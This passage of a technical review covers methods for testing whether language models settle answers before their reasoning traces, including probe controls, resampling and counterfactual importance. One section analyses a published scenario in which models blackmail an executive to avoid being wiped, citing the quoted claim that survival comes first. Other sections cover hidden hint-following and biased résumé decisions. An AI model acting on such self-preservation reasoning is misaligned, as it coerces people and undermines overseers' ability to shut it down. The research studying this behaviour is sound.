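The two teams tested the model on different sets of questions. Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model got right without reasoning, which are the ones that make its reasoning on MMLU-Redux look so performative. Removing these easiest questions narrowed the range of difficulty, which made any effect of difficulty harder to detect.

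They also measured the boundary as a share of the trace, but that share depends on how much the model writes after it settles. If two models both settle after 400 tokens, and one stops at 600 and the other at 2,400, their boundaries fall at 67% and 17%. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), for example, models settled after 25–27% of the trace in thinking mode and after 39–48% with thinking switched off. But the thinking traces were four times as long, so in tokens the models settled more than twice as late. Part of the family effect may come from differences in how much models write after they settle.

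Difficulty also doesn't fully explain Boppana and colleagues' own figures. GPT-OSS's rate falls by 0.208 between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS and R1 differ by 0.215, so changing the model matters there about as much as changing the questions.

The results in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that how well a model's written reasoning matches its internal answer depends on difficulty, or at least on the task. The researchers tested nine models on seven benchmarks using the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its activations at earlier layers. At each step, they checked whether the probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied widely between benchmarks, but a test on four of the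 models found no significant difference between those models (p = 0.45).

On MMLU-Pro, however, four of the nine models scored about 0.9 and the other five between 0.13 and 0.25, a difference that partly cancels out in the averages over all seven benchmarks. The measure is also only a rough indicator of commitment. It tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model that is wrong from start to finish and never mentions the correct answer can score perfect agreement. It also counts any appearance of the answer in the text, whereas Boppana and colleagues' monitor had to ignore mere mentions.

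Model size raises the same problem, because the same question is easier for a larger model. Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had built by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy for the smallest model started near chance and rose mainly in the second half of the trace. Results for the next three were similar, and the probe could read the answer earliest in R1 itself. The smaller models also showed a smaller gap between probe and monitor early on, although R1's gap closed faster. R1 has a different architecture from the others, and the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed at many layers, possibly because probe training was unstable. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* reports no effect of size in thinking mode (p = 0.76) but a clear effect with thinking switched off.

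*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. Across 28,584 continuations of altered traces, models ignored the altered reasoning on easy questions and followed it on hard ones, even to wrong answers. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain, compared with 0.8% for the type of alteration. This comparison does not measure the effect of model family. But the effect of difficulty was steeper in the weaker model and smaller in one trained for reasoning, and the paper concludes that the influence of altered reasoning depends on how hard the question is for the particular model and on how that model was trained.

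On that view, a difference between model families can come from which questions are easy for each and how long each keeps writing. An experimenter could separate these two factors by grouping questions by how often each model answers them correctly without a reasoning trace, then comparing models within each group by the number of tokens they write before and after the answer settles.

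## Controls that show what a probe has read

A probe that predicts a model's final answer early in the trace may be using information in the activations other than a decision. The table lists the main alternatives and a control for each.

| What may explain the probe's score | Control |
|---|---|
| Some answers are more common, or the question's wording hints at the answer | A predictor that always gives the most common answer, and a classifier that sees only the question |
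| Easy questions look different from hard ones | A comparison between two responses to the same question |
| The model discusses options in a regular order, or the label depends on the position in the trace | Shuffled labels |
| The probe has memorised its training examples | A control task with random labels |
| The model is about to write an option's name | A second probe at the same token, trained to predict that name |
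| The probe scores badly because it can't detect a signal that is there | A planted signal |

### What the question gives away

The easiest controls to run don't use activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a predictor that always gives the most common label and a classifier that counts words in the question. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are "yes" and the word-counting classifier is right 68% of the time. A probe with 75% accuracy then adds 7 points over that classifier, while a comparison with coin-flipping would suggest 25.

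Uneven labels are a particular problem when the model has to choose between acting and doing nothing. The model in *Why2Speak* follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. It should speak at only about 13% of those points, so a predictor that always chose silence would be right about 87% of the time. AUC avoids this problem because a predictor that gives every case the same score gets 0.5.

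*Why2Speak* also compares a model that reasons before deciding with a version trained to decide without reasoning. The reasoning model's decision became readable during the trace, while the other version's decision was already readable at the end of the prompt. Probes of this kind can therefore find an early decision when a model makes one, which strengthens the evidence that the reasoning model had not yet decided at that point.

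### Easy questions

A question's difficulty can help a probe predict whether the answer will be correct, or whether it will change, as Datta and colleagues' stopping probe did, but not whether the answer will be A or B. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.84 whether a model would solve a maths problem after only four tokens of its reasoning. Within each level of difficulty, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant as the reasoning went on, so much of the information it used was probably available from the problem itself.

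*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) separated the two explanations more directly. The study used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on synthetic logic questions, taken only from responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens.

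On 1,164 further questions, those token probabilities plus simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. Adding the activations raised the AUC by about 0.05, a gain the test could not distinguish from zero. Kirin then compared a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so its scores reflected more than the difficulty of the question. But a language model trained to make the same prediction from the text of those 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was also in the text.

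Kirin made a mistake in earlier versions of the paper that others could easily repeat, cutting each response at its "final answer" line and calling everything before that line "strictly pre-answer". When Kirin checked 1,557 responses, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the cut. For those responses, the probe could succeed by recognising an answer the model had already written.

### Memorisation by the probe

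Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 12. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

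| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached most of its score by memorising words.

The control works because the words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, unlike the questions in Boppana and colleagues' random-label control. In traces, the recurring feature can be the position in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds on the experiments that copied activations from a trace into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the trace led to correct answers more often than activations from later in the trace. A probe that predicts which activations will lead to correct answers could therefore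 score well by recognising only their position.

One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves any link between position and label but removes the link between the label and anything else in the activation. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so these probes detected more than position.

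*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against choosing probes by selectivity. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe of linguistic knowledge shouldn't be penalised for it, and a more complex probe is less likely to miss what a model has learned. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out what the activations contain. It is weaker if the aim is to find out when the model's answer was fixed, because a powerful probe might compute an answer that the model had not.

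### The option about to be written

A language model uses its activations at each token to predict the next token. When a trace compares several candidate answers, the activations just before a candidate's name must therefore contain information about that name. If that candidate is also the final answer, an answer probe may score well at that point even if the answer is not yet fixed.

To distinguish the next candidate the model would name from its final answer, Han and colleagues trained a small probe to predict each one at the same token. They used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so that nothing superficial marks the right one. They switched off Qwen3.5-4B's thinking mode but prompted it to write out its reasoning before answering. It solved 98.7% of the puzzles.

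In each correct response, they looked for the first wrong candidate that the model named before mentioning the right one, and took the activations at the token just before that name. They found such a token in 353 responses, and the two targets always differ there.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Baseline | Accuracy above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate named | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.732 |
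| Final answer | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.035 |

The baselines are the accuracy of guessing. The baseline for the next candidate is higher because that candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that had merely learned to rule out the right answer would have one fewer to guess among. Han and colleagues define the emission gap as the difference between the two margins,

$$\Delta = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697,$$

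or about 0.70. They report 0.696, presumably because they worked from unrounded figures, with an interval from 0.648 to 0.744. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.575. On a public set of logic puzzles, it was 0.511 for Qwen3.5-4B, but that sample includes places where the model had already named the answer. Only 61 responses met the stricter condition, too few for a verdict under the team's own rules.

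The probe for the final answer shows the same pattern. Its accuracy was 0.182, about chance, sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion named the answer. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before the name and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. If the probe had detected a settled decision, its accuracy should not have dropped as soon as the model wrote the answer.

#### Could the probe have found an early answer?

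An accuracy of 0.221 might only mean that the probe was too weak. To check, Han and colleagues added a representation of the right candidate to the activations at three strengths, retraining the probe and measuring its accuracy each time.

| Strength of the planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.221 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 |
| 0.1 | 0.317 |
| 1.0 | 0.975 |

The probe could therefore detect an answer represented in this way, even at a tenth of full strength. It might still miss an answer that the model represents in some other way.

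Han and colleagues also tried larger probes on activations from before the reasoning began. As they increased the probe's size to 6.3 million parameters, its accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959. On new puzzles, accuracy stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the chance level of 0.176, so the extra capacity only helped the probe memorise the training puzzles.

In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with activations from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place in the same response. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. In this test, the name the model was about to write was largely separate from its eventual answer, though the researchers did not decide in advance how small a change in the answer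 would count as no change.

These results don't show that earlier studies mistook upcoming words for decisions. On DecisionDepth, a probe at the end of the prompt found no sign of the final answer, so there may have been no early decision to find. Han and colleagues also trained a new answer probe at the places where the next name was always wrong, so it could not learn to rely on that name. Most studies train one answer probe on places throughout the trace, where the next name is often the final answer. Counting how often such a probe picks the wrong candidate at places where the next name is wrong would test more directly whether upcoming words skew its predictions.

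### Reproducing early decoding from outside

Boppana and colleagues could read final answers early on multiple-choice exam questions in models with 120 billion parameters or more. Han and colleagues at ThakiCloud tried to reproduce this in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They decided in advance which checks each run had to pass, and reported the runs that failed.

| Model and questions | Text the probe could use | Outcome |
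|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MMLU-Redux | 64 tokens | No early answer found; a shuffled-label control failed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, follow-up | Everything so far | Void: a shuffled-label control failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, follow-up | None trained | Void: option letters did not indicate a choice |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Everything so far | Final answer readable early |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | Everything so far | Final answer readable, but exploratory because training checks had failed |
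| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | Everything so far | Void: probes for the next candidate did not train |
| Qwen3-8B, DecisionDepth | Everything so far | Void: a probe for the next candidate did not train |

In the first run, the probe predicted the final letter with an accuracy of 0.294 a quarter of the way through the trace and 0.915 by the end. Always choosing the most common letter would have given 0.267.

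This is weak evidence against the original result. The probe used a 64-token window and might have missed evidence elsewhere in the text. The 7-billion-parameter model also belongs to the family of smaller models in which Boppana and colleagues found that the answer became readable late. Of the 1,000 sampled questions, 330 were excluded, probably including many of the hardest, because the model gave no final letter within 4,096 tokens.

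The same run shows how shuffled labels can be used as a control. Just before the model first named an option other than its eventual answer, a probe predicted that option with 0.794 accuracy. But a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.426, above the 0.333 or so expected from guessing. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely to come next than others, and a probe can use this pattern to beat chance without detecting anything about the particular response. Han and colleagues therefore did not draw a conclusion, even though the gap remained large after they allowed for the higher baseline.

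Llama-3.1-8B failed for a simpler reason. It discussed the options in order from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter in the text showed only how far down the list the model had got.

#### Qwen3-8B on MMLU

The successful run used an attention probe over all the text so far, as Boppana and colleagues had done. Han and colleagues set the rules for this run before generating any data. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on 467 other MMLU questions, at every point in the reasoning where the next option letter differed from the final answer.

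The result was the reverse of the one on DecisionDepth. At the main layer, the probe for the final answer scored 0.628 above its baseline, and the probe for the next letter scored 0.230 above its own. The difference of 0.398 overstates the contrast, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing. A predictor that gave one letter per question could score perfectly on the final answer, but at best 0.577 on the next letter.

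The part of the trace before the model mentioned any option letter provides better evidence. The probe for the final answer was still 0.402 above its baseline there. It can't have relied on an earlier letter, because there was none, or on the next letter, because that always differed from the final answer. The probe also tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time.

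This experiment supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that an answer can be readable early, using a model a small fraction of the size of theirs. It doesn't show that Qwen3-8B's answer was already fixed. The probe could use activations from the question as well as the reasoning, and it was compared only with always guessing the most common letter. A text classifier trained on the same questions and reasoning might also predict many of the model's answers, including its mistakes. The experiment also can't explain the contrast with DecisionDepth, because the model, the questions, the probe and the places where it read activations were all different.

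### When a probe fails to train

To look for the cause, Han and colleagues ran the attention probe on DecisionDepth with both Qwen models. The probes for the next candidate failed to learn. In a check on Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their training loss, the error that training is meant to lower. With Qwen3-8B, the loss of one probe rose from 1.739 to 1.831 at one layer and from 1.771 to 1.905 at the other. Both final losses are higher than the loss of about 1.79 from spreading probability evenly over the candidates, so the probe did worse than guessing even on its own training data.

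A probe that has learned nothing will score near chance whether or not the activations contain the information. If Han and colleagues had reported only accuracy, the failure would have looked like evidence that the information was absent. There was good reason to think it was present, because the smaller probe had predicted the next candidate on DecisionDepth with an accuracy of 0.966, though with the model's thinking mode off and at selected places. Han and colleagues computed no accuracies for the failed runs and counted them as void.

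An experimenter who gets a low score should first check that the training loss fell, and then that the probe recovers a planted signal. Han and colleagues ran another test on activations from the end of MMLU prompts, and the first version of their probe failed the second check. After they redesigned the planted signal and the probe's representation of the options, the probe recovered the signal with an accuracy of 0.882 at a tenth of full strength. They looked for the model's own answer only after the probe passed this check, and the probe predicted it with an accuracy of 0.266, against 0.250 for guessing. This negative result is more informative than the void runs, but it applies to only one kind of probe at one place in the prompt.

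### Decodable but not decided

Even when a probe passes every control, the model may be unable to use the information the probe has found. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Gemma-2-9B had to say which bracket should close a sequence such as "[{<", which requires counting the open brackets. Probes recovered this count with 82.0% accuracy, but the model answered none of the questions correctly.

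The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the probe could have recovered a number that had just appeared in the text. Ye and colleagues took the activations at the end of each reasoning step, and a typical step reads "Seen '{', stack depth is 2." A score of exactly zero is also odd when there are only a few kinds of closing bracket to choose from, so the model may have answered in the wrong format.

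*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a study of addition, provides better evidence. In 47 + 38, the units add to 15, so a 1 carries into the tens column. Niall Dalton trained probes on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to predict whether a column would receive a carry, whether it would pass one on, and which digit would appear in the answer. The table shows the probes' accuracy, averaged over layers, for the fully trained model.

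| What the probe predicts | End of prompt (%) | Two-thirds through the trace (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into the column | 73.8 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Carry out of the column | 72.7 | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Digit in the answer | 22.7 | 20.6 | 25.2 |

Before the model wrote any reasoning, its activations contained information about the carries. Dalton also stopped the traces at points throughout, forced an answer at each, and recorded when the answer became correct and stayed correct at every later stop. He used traces from three stages of the model's training and had the model from each stage answer from every trace. Halfway through, the answer was stably correct in 0 to 18.8% of cases, depending on the combination of model and traces. At 80% of the way through, the figure was still at most 44.4%. Dalton concludes that a probe could read the carry information before the model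 had settled on an answer.

The carries are only part of the calculation, however, and the probes did not find the answer's digits. Yet on a separate set of 100 problems with two or four digits, the model gave the full sum correctly 98% of the time without any reasoning. It may compute each digit only as it writes it, or it may represent the digits in a way that a linear probe can't detect. In either case, the probe's failure to find the digits would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't already answer.

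Many forced answers were correct at the very start, became wrong once the reasoning began, and recovered only near the end. Dalton points out that this late settling does not necessarily mean the model lost the answer in between. Stopping a trace in the middle of a column may lead the model to give a partial result, even if it would have reached the right sum by continuing. An experimenter can check this by resampling from the same point.

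## Resampling the reasoning to measure what each sentence does

Resampling lets the model continue to its own conclusion, which avoids the guesses that forcing an answer can produce. An experimenter can estimate a sentence's effect by comparing the outcomes with and without it. The main difficulty is that a sentence can seem to make no difference even when it is essential to the reasoning.

### Counterfactual importance

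Bogdan and colleagues call the size of this change the sentence's counterfactual importance. To measure it, the experimenter does the following:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence, leave the sentence out, and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a replacement sentence and runs to a final answer.
2. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and let the model continue 100 times.
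3. In the set without the sentence, discard every continuation whose replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

The continuations that include one sentence also serve as those that leave out the next, so a trace of n sentences needs n + 1 sets.

The third step is needed because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and the original would then be compared with a near copy of itself. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data.

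For the last step, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $P(a)$ be the share of continuations that give answer $a$ when a different sentence replaces the original, and $Q(a)$ the share when the original stays. Then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The result is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 60% without it, and the same wrong answer in all the others. The importance is

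$$0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.23. If an answer appears only when the sentence is missing, the formula divides by zero, so the experimenter has to add a small amount to every count.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that the KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its final answer or away from it. The divergence also grows when continuations switch between wrong answers. In another invented case, half the continuations reach the right answer with or without the sentence. The sentence only raises the share of one wrong answer from 10% to 45% and lowers the share of another from 40% to 5%. Its importance is 0.68 nats, more than twice that of the sentence that raised accuracy by 30 points.

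Du and colleagues instead use the advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning. It is the share of continuations that reach the trace's original answer when resampling starts just after the sentence, minus the share when it starts just before. If those shares are 90% and 60%, the advantage is +0.30. Du and colleagues don't filter out replacements similar to the original sentence, because few different ones remain when the model almost always writes the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain.

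### Why forced answers miss planning sentences

Bogdan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten hard ones that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each, they took one reasoning trace that reached the right answer and another that reached a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories by function.

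Sentences in which the model set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. When Bogdan and colleagues measured the change in forced answers instead, calculations mattered most. These results are compatible. A calculation gives the model a number it needs to answer at once, but once the model has chosen its plan, it will usually do that calculation anyway. The same pattern appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same problems.

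The similarity filter may exaggerate the contrast. An embedding model may well treat "6 × 7 = 42" and "6 × 7 = 48" as nearly the same sentence, and the filter would then discard the continuations where the model made an arithmetic error. Consistent with this, fewer replacements counted as different for calculations than for plans. Anyone using the method on arithmetic should compare the numbers in two sentences as well as their embeddings.

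In one trace, resampling detected a change that forced answers missed. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits, but the model first counted four for each of the five digits and got 20. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. Forced answers showed no such rise, because the model still needed nearly thirty more sentences to work out that the number is 419,430 and convert that to binary.

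The answer to this problem can't have been fixed when the trace began, since a single sentence later in the trace made the correct answer much more likely. But the study can't show how common this is, because Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model's answers varied.

Resampling can also measure how a sentence affects later sentences, by comparing how often similar text appears with and without it. In a problem about the page numbers of a book, the model wrote that the required difference was 89. That sentence raised the probability of six later expressions of doubt or checks by 0.16 to 0.28 each. Comparing only the final answers would not reveal these effects.

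These figures include indirect effects, which pass through everything the model writes in between. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model from attending to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which proposes its own way of linking sentences, criticises resampling as less local and as requiring a lot of computation. This criticism matters for studying how one step leads to the next, but an experimenter needs the total effect to find out when an answer became settled.

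### When the outcome is likely from the first step

Du and colleagues applied resampling to many more problems, including easy ones. They took 30 problems from each of six sets of maths questions and generated ten responses to each with three Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off. They also tested the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on for three of the sets. They ran 50 continuations after each step and called a step consequential if it had very probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than ten percentage points.

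Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's responses were consequential with thinking off, and even fewer with it on. Steps with similar wording could have very different effects. In one geometry problem, the model suggested that it might have made an error in the setup, with no effect. Later it suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models were poor at identifying the consequential steps from the text. Training them for the task helped a good deal on responses with wrong answers but much less on correct ones, so reading a trace is a poor substitute for resampling it.

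Du and colleagues also found that the correct answer was more likely than not at every step in 24% of the smallest model's responses with thinking off and 61% with thinking on. They conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

That conclusion doesn't follow. The model has the same weights in both modes, and thinking mode lets it write a long trace. A continuation from the first step includes nearly all of that trace, so a high success rate may only mean that the model will reliably work out the answer, as with 347 × 286. The 61% may also be too high, because Du and colleagues left out the thinking responses longer than 600 steps, about a fifth of them, which probably included many of the hardest problems.

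Low success rates at the start are easier to interpret. If continuations from the first step reach many different answers, the model would not have given the same answer whatever it wrote next, so in that sense its answer was not fixed. Most wrong answers were of this kind. Only 1–3% of wrong responses with thinking off, and 12.4% with thinking on, were likely to end in the same wrong answer at every step. With thinking on, the model moved towards its wrong answer gradually in 59% of wrong responses and mainly through one step in 24%.

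### Sentences that seem to do nothing

In some traces, every sentence has an importance near zero. The answer may have been fixed from the start, so that the trace did not affect it, or the model may have reasoned in a way that does not depend on any one sentence.

Suppose a model is asked whether 4,137 is prime. Early in the trace, it writes that the digits add up to 15, so the number is divisible by 3. Later it writes that 3 × 1,379 = 4,137. If either sentence is removed, the model still reaches the answer through the other, so both score zero, although the model may have needed at least one of them.

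Studies that delete steps instead of resampling them have the same problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that in four reasoning models, more than 90% of individual steps could be removed without changing the outcome. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing a single step rarely mattered, and attributes this to the model recovering the answer from other steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model with several independent lines of reasoning would seem not to use its trace, even if it used all of them. Showing that a model can do without any single step therefore doesn't show that it could do without all of them.

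A sentence can have no advantage even when it is logically necessary, like the first line of working for 347 × 286. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from whatever point it resumes.

#### Ideas that come back

The removed content may also return later in the trace. If the model leaves out a check but performs it three sentences later, the final answers will be the same with and without the original sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures this persistence as a sentence's resilience.

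The experimenter resamples from the sentence and finds the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample from the matching sentence, and they repeat this until a continuation contains no match. The resilience is the number of times the idea came back. For example, if "I should check the tens column" returns in the first two continuations but not the third, its resilience is 2.

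Macar and colleagues then calculate importance using only continuations from which the idea has disappeared completely. They call this counterfactual++ importance, or importance++. If $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ in the new continuation, then

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big],$$

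where $A$ is the outcome with the sentence in place, $A'$ is the outcome without it, and $\not\approx$ means that two sentences differ in meaning. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only the first replacement, $T_i$, to differ.

This solves the problem of returning content but not the problem of redundancy. In the prime-number example, the digit sum and the division are different ideas, so removing every sentence about one would leave the other. The experimenter would have to remove both together, and the number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the length of the trace.

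### Does a stated motive drive blackmail?

Macar and colleagues developed importance++ to examine a blackmail scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their traces include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

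Macar and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models (two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama-based Nemotron model). For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini classified the sentences by function and rated each response's outcome on a scale from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, and disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, where 0.003 is equivalent to the blackmail rate changing from 50% to 54%. Inserting extra self-preservation statements also made almost no difference. Sentences that set out a plan had much more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation statements work more like rationalisations than causes, and that the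 decision comes from recognising the leverage and forming a plan.

The contrast with planning sentences partly results from how the measure is defined. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without writing something like "email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair", so removing every such sentence makes blackmail unlikely almost by definition. All the categories scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance.

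The score for self-preservation doesn't have this weakness, but it is suspiciously low, because two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same evenly split distribution would differ by about 0.01 nats on average by chance alone. The calculation may have smoothed or pooled the counts, or blackmail may have been nearly certain at most of these points, in which case few sentences of any kind could have changed the outcome.

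All of the sampled traces ended in blackmail, which makes near-certainty more likely. A survival statement might matter more in a trace where the model was still undecided and ended up choosing something else. None of the models was Anthropic's, so the result may not hold for Claude.

A statement may also have no effect because it accurately reports a motive that the prompt has already produced. The prompt describes the coming wipe and tells the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting a sentence from the trace leaves all of this in place. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation influences current models. The result does show that a monitor shouldn't assume the most alarming sentence in a trace led to the action.

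The experiment provides less evidence about when the models decided. To find out whether they had decided on blackmail before writing their reasoning, an experimenter would first measure what share of fresh runs from the same prompt end in blackmail. If only half do, the prompt alone did not determine the choice.

### How a hint acts through the trace

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to track how a hint influences a trace that never mentions it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a hint, attributed to a professor, that pointed to a wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times in both forms and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

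They then copied the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue from there 100 times, and counted how many continuations gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Because the new prompt lacked the hint, the hint could influence the answer only through the text the model had written when the hint was in its prompt.

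The share of hinted answers grew as the transplanted part got longer, usually gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. If one early sentence had carried all of the hint's influence, the share would have jumped at that sentence and then levelled off. Macar and colleagues call the gradual pattern nudged reasoning, meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included the hint.

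Copying is less of a problem here than in Zaman and Srivastava's transplants of finished traces, because the share of hinted answers typically began to rise well before the end of the trace. But some rise was inevitable because every chosen trace ended in the hinted answer, so the curve's gradual shape is more informative than its final height.

Even a gradual rise doesn't rule out an early decision. If the model had chosen the hinted answer at once and then argued for it, each new argument would also have made an unhinted model more likely to give that answer. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly reflect post-hoc reasoning of this kind. They still prefer to call the traces genuine but biased reasoning, partly because hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. An experimenter can test for an early decision by leaving the hint in the prompt and resampling from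 the start. If the answers vary widely, the hint alone did not fix the outcome.

Du and colleagues did leave a cue in the prompt, and their results look quite different. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 anecdotes whose author most people had judged to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it.

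This is compatible with the gradual rise that Macar and colleagues found. When the cue stays in the prompt, it influences every continuation, so the outcome can be almost certain from the first sentence even if the model still works towards it through the trace. When the experimenter removes the hint, it can influence the continuation only through the text already written, and that effect builds up gradually. The cue in Du and colleagues' experiment was also much more persuasive than most hints.

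#### Bias in reading résumés

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues resampled many traces, running only one continuation from each sentence. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers varied the name on each of eight résumés to suggest a Black or white, female or male candidate, and generated 500 traces for each version. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the share of "yes" decisions within each group.

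The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already led to the rejection. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points. In a separate statistical estimate, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. The estimate relies on correlations and was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, but it suggests that much of the bias worked through the content of the traces, which almost never mention race or gender as a reason.

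### Text the model would not have written

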